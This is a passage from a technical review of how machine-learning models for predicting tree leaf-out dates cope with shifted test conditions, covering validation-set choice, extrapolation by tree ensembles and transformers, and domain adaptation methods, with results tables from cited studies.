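Error ratio = error on season j after training on season i / error on season j after training on season j

This is the same comparison as Largeau and colleagues' robustness gap, expressed as a ratio. The table gives the correlation between energy distance and the logarithm of the error ratio.

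| Region | Correlation | Training season | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern mid-latitudes | 0.57 | December–February | 0.48 |
| Northern tropics | 0.45 | March–May | 0.27 |
| Southern tropics | 0.47 | June–August | 0.35 |
| Southern mid-latitudes | 0.54 | September–November | 0.21 |

Error increased with energy distance in every group, but the relationship was loose. Based on the squared correlations, energy distance accounted for about a third of the variation in error in the northern mid-latitudes and only about 4% among models trained on September–November. The rank correlation for those models was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero.

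The evidence is also more limited than the number of models suggests. Four seasons form only six pairs, so each region has only six distinct energy distances, even though most regions contribute 252 points to the correlations.

Some exceptions to the trend have a clear cause. Emulators trained on December–February in the north predicted the thermal radiation reaching the ground better in March–May than in September–November, although March–May was further from the training data in energy distance. This radiation depends mainly on air temperature and humidity, and early spring is closer to winter in both. The distance over all inputs was larger because of variables that matter less for this prediction. For leaf-out, a developer could compute the distance using only late-winter and spring weather.

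In a few cases the error ratio was below 1. Models trained on September–November data predicted some summer cloud changes better than models trained on summer data, because the autumn data covered nearly the whole summer range as well as more extreme cases. The direction of a shift can therefore matter as much as its size, but energy distance is the same whichever of the two datasets is used for training.

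Whether these results apply to climate change is less certain. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and Posner note in *Beyond In-Distribution Skill* that the shift between seasons is larger than the shift from climate change. In a separate experiment, the 2026 study compared up to 200 small networks that predicted monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, networks with lower errors on an unseen season also tended to have lower errors on 2019–2025 after training on 1979–1988. The correlation was unreliable where the climate shift was weak.

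### Shift within the training range and beyond it

A shift within the training range changes how often conditions occur. If the training springs run from 4 to 12 °C and most test springs are between 10 and 12 °C, the distribution has moved a long way, but the training set still covers every test temperature. The model's errors may be larger on the test springs because it had few warm examples or because fitting the more common, cooler springs worsened its fit to the warm ones. Giving more weight to the warm training springs could help. The training set has no springs at 14 °C to reweight, so predictions there depend on how the model extrapolates.

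Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*. They call a test set "statistically" out of distribution if some attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and "representationally" out of distribution if its records lie outside the region the training data cover when all features are considered together. They built over 700 tests by holding out groups of materials, such as all those that contain a given element or all crystals with a given symmetry. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements.

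Most of these tests were easy. On one large database, a neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the held-out elements, and XGBoost did so for 68%. To find out why, Li and colleagues projected the materials' features onto a two-dimensional map and estimated the density of training data at each test material's position. They counted a material as inside the training region if that density was above a threshold.

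| Materials held out | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|
| Those with five or more elements | 92% |
| Those with any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Those with magnesium | 76% |
| Those with oxygen | 13% |
| Those with hydrogen | 13% |

Among the oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 for some of the materials inside the region and close to zero for those outside. Success on materials with five or more elements mostly shows interpolation, because 92% of the test set lies inside the region, though earlier researchers had presented it as an emergent ability of large networks. In the version published in 2025, Li and colleagues conclude that most out-of-distribution tests also mostly show interpolation.

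In the symmetry tests, removing a category from the training set can leave nearly identical records behind. A slight distortion changes a cubic crystal's symmetry, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains almost cubic ones. The Swiss temperature split could have the same weakness if the coolest test year is only a few hundredths of a degree warmer than the warmest validation year, and the warmest validation year is barely warmer than the warmest training year.

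The distinction also affects how a developer should respond to a bad score. More training data steadily reduced errors on materials with five or more elements. But for hydrogen compounds, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials made the error five times larger, because the extra data contained no hydrogen and strengthened a bias learned from other compounds.

Whether a record lies inside the training region depends partly on how the model represents it. Most of the models described an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its group in the periodic table, so an unseen element could resemble ones in the training data. A language model that processed each element's name as a separate piece of text did worst on most held-out elements, although it did well on a random split. The map also distorts distances because it squeezes many features into two dimensions,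 and density on the map predicted errors only on average.

#### A vegetation model tested on an unseen continent

Distance on the ground can be equally misleading. In *Spatially Far, Ecologically Close*, Robin, Weynants and colleagues (2024) trained a network to forecast how green vegetation would look from space over the next 85 days. They trained one version on data from the whole world and another on data from everywhere except Africa, then tested both in Africa. Leaving Africa out of the training data raised the RMSE by only 6.84% and lowered R² from 0.67 to 0.66.

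Robin and colleagues suggest that plants in similar climates respond to weather in similar ways, wherever they grow. The results by vegetation type fit this explanation fairly well. The largest increase in RMSE, 7.9%, was in tropical grassland and savanna, where 56% of the samples are African, so the second version lost most of its examples. Even there, rainfall, temperature and average greenness had the same range in the remaining training data as in Africa. Solar radiation and surface pressure differed more. In mountain grassland and Mediterranean vegetation, the RMSE was slightly lower without African training data.

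The small loss may have other causes. The network receives a year of satellite images of each place before forecasting the next season, so it has a local history even for places absent from training. PhenoFormer, by contrast, gets no past leaf-out dates for a new site. Robin and colleagues also note that African vegetation may be easier to predict because it varies less, which would limit what the result implies for other continents.

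### The area of applicability

*Predicting into unknown space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) gives a way to decide which individual records are too far from the training data. It defines a model's area of applicability as the area where the model's cross-validation error holds on average. Cross-validation divides the training data into parts called folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others.

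Their method starts by standardising every input and multiplying it by its importance in the fitted model, so that irrelevant inputs have little effect on distances. It then finds the training record nearest to each new one and divides that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training records. The result is the dissimilarity index:

DI = distance to the nearest training record / average distance between training records

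Suppose a new spring differs from the nearest training spring by one standard deviation in both temperature and rainfall, and temperature has importance 3 and rainfall importance 1. The distance between them is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. If training springs are on average 4 apart, the index is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

To set the cut-off, Meyer and Pebesma compute the index for each training record using only neighbours from other folds, and take the value that 95% of the records stay below. New records above it are outside the area. According to *waywiser* (2023), a paper on software for assessing spatial models, the 2021 journal version uses a different cut-off, the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.1 and 0.3, the cut-off would be 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

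Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95% rule from 972 simulations in which they knew the true values everywhere in Europe. In one of these, a model trained at 50 random locations had a cross-validation RMSE of 0.08. Its true RMSE was 0.07 inside the area of applicability and 0.38 outside. The index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error. The spread of predictions across the model's 500 trees, a common measure of uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the errors.

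Results on real data would probably be worse. The simulated target was a clear function of the inputs, so most of the error came from gaps in the training data. Leaf-out dates also vary for reasons the weather record does not capture, and the index cannot predict that part of the error. A high index means the model's accuracy is unknown, and the prediction may still be good. Another weakness is that the nearest-neighbour rule lets one isolated training record bring its surroundings into the area. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) addresses this by also counting how many training records lie within the cut-off distance.

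The choice of folds changes the size of the area. With 500 training points in 50 tight clusters, random folds gave a cross-validation RMSE of 0.021, while holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Random folds also gave a considerably smaller area, because nearly every training point had a close neighbour in another fold, which made the cut-off low. The true error within each area was close to the estimate, at 0.024 for random folds and 0.043 for whole clusters.

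For the Swiss chronological split, the folds should therefore be whole years. The developer could then report the share of test site-years inside the area and the model's error inside and outside it. A few seasonal summaries would be better inputs than 2,555 daily values, since nearest-neighbour distances become less informative in so many dimensions. But the index uses only the inputs, so it can't detect whether trees respond differently to the same weather, for example because valley and mountain trees differ genetically.

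## Choosing the validation set

After building a shifted test set and measuring the shift, a developer still has to choose a validation set. Developers may use validation scores to choose the type of model, its settings or when to stop training. These choices favour whatever works in the validation conditions, so changing the validation set can change the test score even when the test set stays the same.

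Suppose a developer trains a network on cool years and saves it after 20, 60 and 200 passes through the data. The errors below are invented and are given in days.

| Passes | Random part of the cool years | Slightly warmer years | Warm test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.3 |
| 60 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 10.4 |

A developer who validates on a random part of the cool years keeps the version with 200 passes, which has a test error of 10.4 days. If the developer validates on slightly warmer years instead, they keep the version with 60 passes, which has an error of 9.5 days. To choose the best version, which has an error of 9.3 days, they would need validation records as warm as the test years.

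### Random, intermediate or test-like records

Validating on a random part of the training data assumes that the best version of a model in familiar conditions is also the best in new ones. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives counterexamples in which saved versions of a network score well on such a validation set and badly on the test set. Its explanation is that spurious correlations in the validation set mislead the selection. A pattern that holds only in the training conditions also holds in a random part of them, so using it raises a network's validation score.

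The validation set can also come from conditions between those of training and test, as in the Swiss shifted splits. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) defines a broader category of validation sets that follow neither the training nor the test distribution. This approach assumes that models that perform well on the validation conditions will also perform well on the test conditions. That is more plausible if both sets differ from the training data in the same direction, as when the validation years are warm and the test years warmer still. However, the model then cannot train on the labelled records most like the test set.

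A validation set that resembles the test conditions is the best guide for choosing a model, but it requires labels from conditions that the model is not supposed to see before the test. Researchers call this oracle selection. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from sensor data, reports results from both oracle selection and ordinary validation, but warns that oracle selection leaks information and is unattainable in real use.

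Some researchers make a validation set by altering training records to imitate the test conditions. *PEER pressure* (2025), a paper on image recognition, tuned its settings on the test data and then repeated the comparison with a validation set made this way. The method suits images because changing the colours in a photo of a dog leaves its label correct, but it does not suit leaf-out, because adding 2 °C to every day of a spring would also change the leaf-out date, and nobody has observed the new date.

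### Random validation on TabReD

Rubachev and colleagues validated their TabReD models on the period just before the test period, because this resembles real use. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, kept the same test sets and changed only how they divided the earlier data. When they chose the validation records at random, the average test score of every model improved.

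The table shows the average improvement over the eight datasets, as a percentage increase in AUC or decrease in RMSE. It also includes a split that Cai and Ye propose, which validates on the earliest data. The last two columns give the change in the standard deviation between runs.

| Family | Model | Gain, random | Gain, proposed | Spread, random | Spread, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain networks | MLP | 4.30% | 3.50% | +2% | +30% |
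| | MLP-PLR | 0.73% | 0.75% | +126% | +51% |
| | SNN | 1.38% | 1.38% | +44% | +17% |
| | DCNv2 | 2.11% | 3.01% | 0% | +9% |
| Transformer | FT-Transformer | 3.76% | 2.78% | 0% | +6% |
| Retrieval | TabR | 2.00% | 2.20% | +224% | +82% |
| | ModernNCA | 2.53% | 2.49% | +75% | −11% |
| Ensemble of networks | TabM | 1.51% | 1.25% | +44% | +38% |
| Decision trees | XGBoost | 1.79% | 2.06% | +456% | −15% |
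| | CatBoost | 2.09% | 2.37% | +105% | −31% |
| | LightGBM | 1.73% | 2.14% | +616% | +9% |
| Average | | 2.17% | 2.18% | +154% | +17% |

All the training and validation records are older than the test records, so training on future data does not explain this result. The random validation score is still a poor forecast of the test score, because many validation records come from the same days as training records. To be useful for choosing between candidate versions, however, it only has to rank them well.

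Most of the gain from random validation comes from two datasets, Ecom Offers and Sberbank Housing. XGBoost improved by 7.6% on the first and 7.2% on the second, but its average change on the other six was −0.1%. TabM, the two retrieval models and the two other tree models had average changes between −0.5% and +0.3% on those six datasets. On loan defaults, random validation made all six models worse.

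The plain MLP's large gain is also misleading. With the original split, its AUC on loan defaults was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The proposed split raised it to 0.55, which accounts for more than half of the MLP's average gain. Cai and Ye call comparing the MLP with the stronger models on this dataset meaningless.

### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye give two reasons why validating on the latest period did worse. The first is training lag, the time between the last training record and the test period. If the newest records go into the validation set, the model cannot learn from the data most like the test data. The second is validation bias, which arises when the validation set is closer to the training data than the test set is. The developer then selects a version that performs well under a small shift, although the shift to the test set is larger.

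To separate these effects, they compared pairs of splits with equal numbers of training records and equal numbers of validation records. The splits leave some of the earlier data unused:

| Split | Order in time before the test period |
|---|---|
| a | Training, unused, validation |
| b | Unused, training, validation |
| c | Training, validation, unused |
| d | Validation, training, unused |

Splits a and b have the same validation set, but the training data in b extends to a later date. Using b instead of a improved the scores of MLP-PLR, ModernNCA and TabM by an average of 1.62%. ModernNCA gained the most, at 2.19%. This makes sense because it bases each prediction on similar training records and benefits from recent ones.

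Splits a and c have the same training set, but in c the validation set comes immediately after it and the test set comes much later. Moving the validation set later, as in a, improved scores by 0.59% on average and by 0.83% for TabM. Validation bias therefore seems to matter less than training lag.

Almost all of the gain from a shorter lag again comes from Ecom Offers and Sberbank Housing. On the weather data, all three models did slightly worse when trained on more recent records. Cai and Ye note that Ecom Offers and Sberbank Housing have the least even sampling over time, so equal numbers of records can cover very different lengths of time. A developer whose records are evenly spaced may gain much less.

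#### Validating on the earliest data

The proposed split puts the earliest records in the validation set and trains on everything from then until the test period. This removes the training lag. It also reduces validation bias if conditions change about as much going back in time as going forward.

The comparison of b and d tests this assumption. Both have the same lag, but the validation records in d come before the training data instead of after them. Scores were 0.91% worse in d, so the earlier data were somewhat less useful for validation. Cai and Ye accept this loss because it is smaller than the 1.62% gain from the shorter lag.

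For the Swiss trees, the proposed split would mean validating on the 1950s, training on 1961–2012 and testing on 2013–2022. The developer would then select the version that best predicts a cooler decade for use in a warmer one. If the network makes different mistakes in cold and warm springs, that version could be a bad choice. The split seems better suited to data with weekly or yearly cycles, where the past and the future may differ from the present in similar ways.

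*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) distinguishes choosing a model's settings from designing the rule for choosing them, and points out that researchers may design a rule using results from the same benchmark on which they evaluate it. Cai and Ye did this with their proposed split, which they developed from test results on the eight TabReD datasets before reporting its gain on those datasets. The 2.18% gain may therefore be somewhat optimistic for new data.

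#### How unstable random validation is

On average, random validation more than doubled the spread between runs, while the proposed split increased it by 17%. A developer who makes only one random split could get a noticeably worse model than the average suggests.

However, the two figures measure different things. For random validation, Cai and Ye pooled three random divisions with 15 seeds each, whereas for the time-based splits they varied only the seed. Tree models change very little with the seed, so almost any change in the data produces a huge percentage increase in the standard deviation. On loan defaults, the standard deviation of XGBoost's AUC rose from 0.0005 to 0.0091. A standard deviation of 0.0091 is large enough to matter, but a fairer comparison would also have varied the dates in the time-based splits.

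The model with the best average rank also depended on the validation set. It was TabM with random validation and CatBoost with the proposed split.

### The selection rule can change the winner

Researchers in image recognition met this problem earlier. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine training methods on seven datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one and selected settings by three rules. They trained 45,900 networks in all.

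One rule used random parts of the training domains for validation. Another left out each training domain in turn, chose the settings with the best average score on the omitted domains, and retrained on all the training domains. The third, oracle selection, chose settings by their score on the test domain, but was limited to 20 candidates per method and did not allow early stopping. The table gives average accuracy for ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and MMD. IRM is designed to learn features that let the same classifier work in every domain, and MMD makes feature distributions similar across domains.

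| Selection rule | Ordinary training | IRM | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

Ordinary training beats both alternatives under the first rule but loses to both under oracle selection. If one group used oracle selection for its new method and another used ordinary validation for the baseline, the new method could seem better for that reason alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore recommend that researchers specify a selection rule for each method and clearly label oracle results.

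One artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, accounts for about four-fifths of the fall from 67.0% to 63.8%. Without it, IRM's lead under oracle selection becomes a deficit of almost two points. The dataset contains handwritten digits whose colour helps to predict the label, but the relation between colour and label differs between domains. The choice of selection rule matters most on this dataset because the relation between input and label changes, which is called concept shift.

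*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested networks on combinations of attributes absent from training, such as a familiar shape in a colour it never had before. Here too, validation on a random 10% of the training data usually led to better choices than validation on one unseen combination, though it still left an average gap of 9.26% to oracle selection. A single combination may not represent the others, so a shifted validation set is not automatically better than a random one.

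### Crop yields and their apparent drivers

In *Cross-Validation Strategy Impacts the Performance and Interpretation of Machine Learning Models*, Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023) found that shifted validation could help models predict maize yields, and that it also changed the explanation of what drives those yields. They trained random forests, which average many decision trees, to predict yield anomalies from 37 climate variables. The yields came from the LPJmL simulator, so the researchers knew which processes had produced them. They withheld the last six years and two regions for testing.

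The remaining data were divided into 20 folds in six ways: at random, by year, by latitude, by location, by location and year together, and by clusters of similar climate. Random folds gave an estimated R² of 0.82, but the same kind of model reached only 0.40 in the withheld regions and years. The other five schemes gave lower estimates than random folds.

Sweet and colleagues then used each scheme to choose settings and select at most 20 variables. The median R² in the withheld regions and years was 0.42 with folds by year or by climate, and 0.37 with random folds. Folds by location gave much worse results than random ones, so a harder validation task did not always lead to a better model. The gain over an untuned model with all 37 variables was small, as that model reached 0.40.

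In the maize study, each model trained on about 95% of the data under every scheme, so the schemes differed little in training lag, and the comparison mainly shows how well each scheme selects variables and settings. On TabReD, random validation beat a later validation period, but it also gave the model newer training data. The two results therefore do not necessarily conflict. Both fit the view that recent data are valuable for training and that suitably shifted data can be valuable for selection.

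Sweet and colleagues measured each variable's apparent importance by shuffling it within a fold and recording how far R² fell. Solar radiation three months before sowing ranked fifth with random folds but fell to the bottom third with climate clusters, where radiation three months after sowing ranked fifth instead. The climate-cluster ranking is more plausible because crops grow after sowing, although soil can carry over some effects of earlier weather. When the researchers removed the temperature, radiation and rainfall for that month before sowing, accuracy rose slightly in the withheld regions and years.

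The forest models were nearly identical under all the schemes, so the difference came from the data used to evaluate them. Folds by year gave almost the same ranking of variables as random folds, with a rank correlation of 0.99, while the correlation between climate clusters and random folds was 0.71. This is probably because one year's climate resembles another's, so the model did not have to extrapolate. Someone who wants to know what drives leaf-out dates should therefore not rely on a split by year alone.

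### What the Swiss validation sets imitate

In their shifted splits, Jiang and colleagues validate on intermediate conditions: the decade before the test decade, the next warmest years or the next highest sites. They select the version of each network that performs best on this validation set. The adaptation methods also train on unlabelled weather data from the validation and test sets.

| Data | Ordinary network | Network with adaptation |
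|---|---|---|
| Training weather and dates | Fitting | Fitting |
| Validation weather | Selection | Selection and adaptation |
| Validation dates | Selection | Selection |
| Test weather | Prediction only | Adaptation and prediction |
| Test dates | Scoring only | Scoring only |

This imitates the situation of a developer who has some dates from moderately warmer years and already has daily weather for the conditions of interest. Climate projections fit this description fairly well, as does filling in missing dates at a station once the weather is known.

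A developer making a forecast in March, or transferring a model to a much warmer country with no leaf-out records, would have no intermediate leaf-out dates for selecting a version of the model, so this setup does not imitate either case. Jiang and colleagues describe the target conditions as having no labels, but their target data include the validation set, and they use its leaf-out dates to select a version.

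Even for projections, the imitation is imperfect. The adapted networks train on estimates of the weather that occurred in the test site-years, whereas a simulation of 2080 has its own errors, and a network could adapt to those as well as to the warmer climate.

The chronological split also leaves a gap between the training and test periods, because the model never trains on 2003–2012. After selecting the settings, a developer could refit the network on 1951–2012 before testing it. This might help on the test decade, but the benefit for distant projections is less certain. Extending the training data from 2012 to 2022 only shortens the gap to 2080 from 68 years to 58, though it also adds some of the warmest springs on record.

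Differences in tuning could also affect the comparison between adaptation methods. For fairness, Jiang and colleagues gave the adaptation term in CORAL, a rival method, the same weight as the one in their own method. But the two terms measure different things, and CORAL might have done better with a weight chosen on the validation set.

They also compared versions of their method that order records by year, by temperature or by elevation. The scores for the version by year match its test scores, so this comparison seems to have used the test sets. If the comparison influenced their choice of version, that was oracle selection, but the effect would be small because ordering by year beat ordering by temperature by at most 0.05 days.

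### A rule for each kind of deployment

The developer should choose the validation set according to how people will use the model, and apply the same rule to every model in a comparison. If the validation records are valuable for training, the developer can refit the selected model on them, using the number of passes chosen earlier. The developer must do this before the test, or the test score will be for a different model from the one in use.

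| Intended use | Validation set | Further step |
|---|---|---|
| New records from the same conditions | Random groups, such as whole site-years | Keep near-duplicates in the same group |
| The near future, with regular retraining | Random blocks of time, or the latest period | Repeat random divisions; refit if the latest period was withheld |
| A warmer climate, decades ahead | The warmest labelled years outside the test set | Refit on the training and validation years |
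| Sites higher than any in the record | The highest labelled sites outside the test set | Refit on the training and validation sites |
| New conditions with a few labelled records | Some of those records | Limit the number of candidates in advance and test on the other records |
| New conditions with inputs but no labels | The labelled records closest to those conditions | Use the unlabelled inputs for adaptation and state which ones |
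| Finding the drivers of an outcome | Clusters of records with similar inputs | Check whether other schemes identify the same drivers |

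## How models fail on the shifted sets

Not all of the Swiss models that did best on a random split also did best on the latest decade. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues compared PhenoFormer with eight process-based models of spring, random forests, gradient boosting (the method behind XGBoost), and a linear model that uses only the mean temperature from March to May. The table gives R² for spring dates, averaged over nine species.

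| Model | Random site-years | Random whole years | Chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhenoFormer, best version | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| PhenoFormer, weather only | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient boosting, monthly weather | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Gradient boosting, daily weather | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Random forest, monthly weather | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| M1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Linear model | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
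| Null model | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

The best version of PhenoFormer also receives each site's coordinates and elevation, and learns to predict flowering dates as well as leaf-out.

In the middle column, the test years are new to the model but no warmer than the training years. Monthly boosting lost 0.05 when the test years were new and another 0.15 when they were also later and warmer. Daily boosting lost 0.15 and then 0.08, so its main problem was unseen years. Its 3,255 inputs per site-year give it many ways to identify a spring that is already in its training data from other sites. PhenoFormer's best version lost 0.07 and then 0.02, so most of its fall from 0.60 to 0.51 had little to do with warming.

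Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues emphasise PhenoFormer's lead of 0.13 over monthly boosting, the best traditional machine-learning method. The linear model does better than boosting on this split, and PhenoFormer leads it by only 0.06, or 0.6 days of RMSE. The way tree ensembles extrapolate is a simpler explanation for the gap between PhenoFormer and boosting than the one the team gives, which is that the network is robust because it can extract patterns from a weather series. The linear model extracts no such patterns, and it lost only 0.02 between the random and chronological splits.

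Training one network on all nine species also raised R² from 0.48 to 0.51 on the chronological split, but it did not help on random site-years. Sainte Fare Garnot and colleagues suggest that features useful for many species are more robust. It may also help that a separate birch network is trained on only seven springs, while a shared network is also trained on beech and larch records since 1951.

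### Why tree ensembles go flat

A regression tree uses a series of thresholds to divide the training records into groups, and predicts the average target of the group a new record falls into. Suppose four training springs have mean temperatures of 4, 6, 8 and 10 °C, and leaves open on days 130, 120, 110 and 100. A fully grown tree puts its thresholds halfway between these temperatures, at 5, 7 and 9 °C, so it predicts day 100 for every spring above 9 °C.

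| Test spring | True date, if the trend continues | Straight line | One tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| 12 °C | 90 | 90 | 100 | 104 |
| 14 °C | 80 | 80 | 100 | 104 |

The forest does slightly worse than the single tree because each of its trees is trained on a sample of four springs drawn with replacement. About 32% of these samples lack the warmest spring, and a tree trained on one of them predicts the date of the warmest spring in its sample. The average prediction over many trees is day 103.8.

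*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a random forest can never predict a value outside the range of its training targets, because it averages them. In the paper's forecasts of Iowa corn yields from earlier years' data, random forests did no better than ordinary linear regression. Boosting adds its trees together instead of averaging them, so its predictions can fall slightly outside the range of the training targets, but they still go flat because every tree is constant beyond its last threshold.

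*Progression* (2024) compared four methods on test inputs well beyond the training data, and a random forest did worst under every shift. Forests that extrapolate linearly did much better, but linear extrapolation can also fail where the real relation levels off.

Flat extrapolation can explain only part of the Swiss result, because few springs in the test decade were warmer than every spring in the training data. A warm April on a mountain is similar to an ordinary April in a valley. But a tree chooses each threshold using only the records in the group that its earlier thresholds created. Suppose the first threshold is a January temperature that separates mountain sites from valley sites, and no mountain site in the training data had an April above 5 °C. The tree then predicts the same date for a mountain April at 7 °C as for one at 5 °C, even if hundreds of valley records have Aprils at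 7 °C. Less than a degree of warming could push many sites outside the temperature range of their own group in the training data.

This explanation could be tested by plotting each ensemble's errors against how warm each spring was for the site. If the explanation is right, predictions at every elevation should be too late in springs unusually warm for the site.

One way to avoid this problem is to have the trees predict the parameters of another model instead of the target. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) does this for time series, and its forecasts can fall outside the training range even though the parameters cannot. For leaf-out, trees could predict how much warmth the buds at a site need, and a degree-day sum could convert that into a date that keeps getting earlier in warmer springs.

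### Why the network stops near day 150

Jiang and colleagues used a PhenoFormer with two transformer layers instead of one. Without adaptation, it had an R² of 0.50 on the chronological split, 0.41 on the temperature split and 0.17 on the elevation split. On the high sites, it rarely predicted dates later than about day 150. This looks like the flat predictions of a decision tree, but a neural network has no split thresholds that would produce them.

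Layer normalisation, which transformers use throughout, is a possible cause. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components from each component and divides the result by their standard deviation. This turns both (2, 4, 6) and (3, 6, 9) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the layers that follow cannot distinguish the two vectors, even though the second was one and a half times as large as the first.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, trained small networks on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Outside the training range, the plain networks' predictions continued the local trend, while those of networks with one layer normalisation quickly levelled off, wherever it was placed. They also proved that the average prediction of an infinitely wide network with layer normalisation stays within a finite bound, however extreme the input.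 The bound grows with the size of the training set, so it can be far looser than the range in which predictions levelled off in their experiments.

Once trained, PhenoFormer cannot predict a date later than a certain limit, whatever the weather. It uses the original transformer layer, which ends with a normalisation, so the 64 numbers that describe each species always form a vector of length √64 = 8 before a learned rescaling. A linear decoder then turns the rescaled vector into a date, which limits the date too. The limit may be well after day 150, so normalisation makes a plateau possible but may not have caused this one.

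Another explanation is that networks give a default answer when inputs are unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets and found that predictions moved towards the best constant prediction as inputs became less like the training data. For squared error, that constant is the mean training target. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's constant terms determined most of the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to cause errors.

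If this were the whole explanation, predictions for the coldest sites would move back towards the mean training date. A plateau near day 150 is more consistent with normalisation, although a partial drift towards the mean would also make the latest predictions too early.

The network may also give too little weight to June weather. In the first study, PhenoFormer relied mostly on weather between days 50 and 150, when leaves open at most sites. A network trained only on lower sites would probably rely even less on later weather. Two mountain springs that differ only in June would then get almost the same prediction, which would blur the differences among the latest trees. This cannot create a ceiling by itself, since a cold April and May could still produce a late predicted date. An easy check would be to swap in another year's June weather at the high sites and see whether the predictions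 change.

### How adversarial adaptation works

Domain adaptation researchers call the labelled training data the source domain and the unlabelled data the target domain. Many of their methods make the two domains look alike inside the network, hoping that a decoder fitted to source dates will then also work on the target. DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, does this by training two parts of a network against each other. In the Swiss version, each training step works as follows:

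1. The algorithm draws a batch of source and target site-years.
2. The feature extractor, here everything up to the end of the second transformer layer, turns each weather series into a set of features.
3. The decoder predicts leaf-out dates for the source site-years, and the date loss is its mean squared error.
4. A small network called the discriminator guesses from the features whether each site-year comes from the source or the target. The domain loss is high when it guesses badly.
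5. The algorithm adjusts the discriminator to reduce the domain loss. It adjusts the feature extractor to reduce the date loss but increase the domain loss.

The last step needs only a small change to ordinary training. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the discriminator. It passes features forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ sets the strength of the adaptation. The feature extractor therefore minimises

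Date loss − λ × domain loss

Suppose raising one of its weights increases the date loss at a rate of 0.2 and reduces the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.6, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The algorithm lowers the weight by more than it would for the date loss alone, because lowering it also worsens the discriminator's predictions. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), this process produces features that no longer depend on the domain but still help predict the labels.

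#### How alignment turns a shift into a bias

Jiang and colleagues point out that perfect alignment of the final features would also align the predictions, which could then not follow a change in the dates. The size of the resulting bias is easy to work out. Write G for the final features and d for the decoder that both domains share. If G has the same distribution in both domains, so does d(G), and the mean prediction must be the same too. A network fitted by squared error predicts roughly the right mean on its training data. With m for the mean training date and m′ for the mean target date,

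Mean prediction in the target = mean prediction in the source ≈ m

Average error in the target ≈ m − m′

In the temperature split, larch needles emerge almost 8 days earlier in the test years than in the training years. If the training mean is day 120 and the target mean is day 112, a perfectly aligned network still predicts day 120 on average, 8 days late. If its errors also have a standard deviation of 9 days, its RMSE is √(9² + 8²) = 12.0 days.

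*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) proves a related result for models whose predictions must have the same distribution in two groups of people. The mean absolute errors in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' mean targets, so for an 8-day difference they must total at least 8 days. This is a weak limit for leaf-out models, whose absolute errors are already around 7 days. The bias calculation is more informative because it also uses the network's fit to the source dates.

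Alignment can fail even when the labels have the same distribution in both domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with source inputs between −1 and 0 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 between −½ and 1½, and 0 elsewhere, so half the labels in each domain are 1. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes them match perfectly, but the upper half then has label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. A rule that labels every source input correctly therefore gets every target input wrong. For leaf-out, the equivalent mistake would be to match a mild mountain spring with a cold valley spring that led to a different date.

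#### The adaptation methods on the Swiss splits

Jiang and colleagues tested DANN and four other existing methods on the same network. The table includes their own method, MIRANDA, and M1.

| Model | R², chronological | R², temperature | R², elevation | RMSE, elevation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 11.7 days |
| DANN | 0.49 | 0.38 | −0.20 | 14.0 days |
| ADDA | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.61 | 16.2 days |
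| CORAL | 0.51 | 0.42 | −0.16 | 13.8 days |
| DANL | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 12.9 days |
| AdaBN | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.14 | 13.7 days |
| MIRANDA | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 11.3 days |
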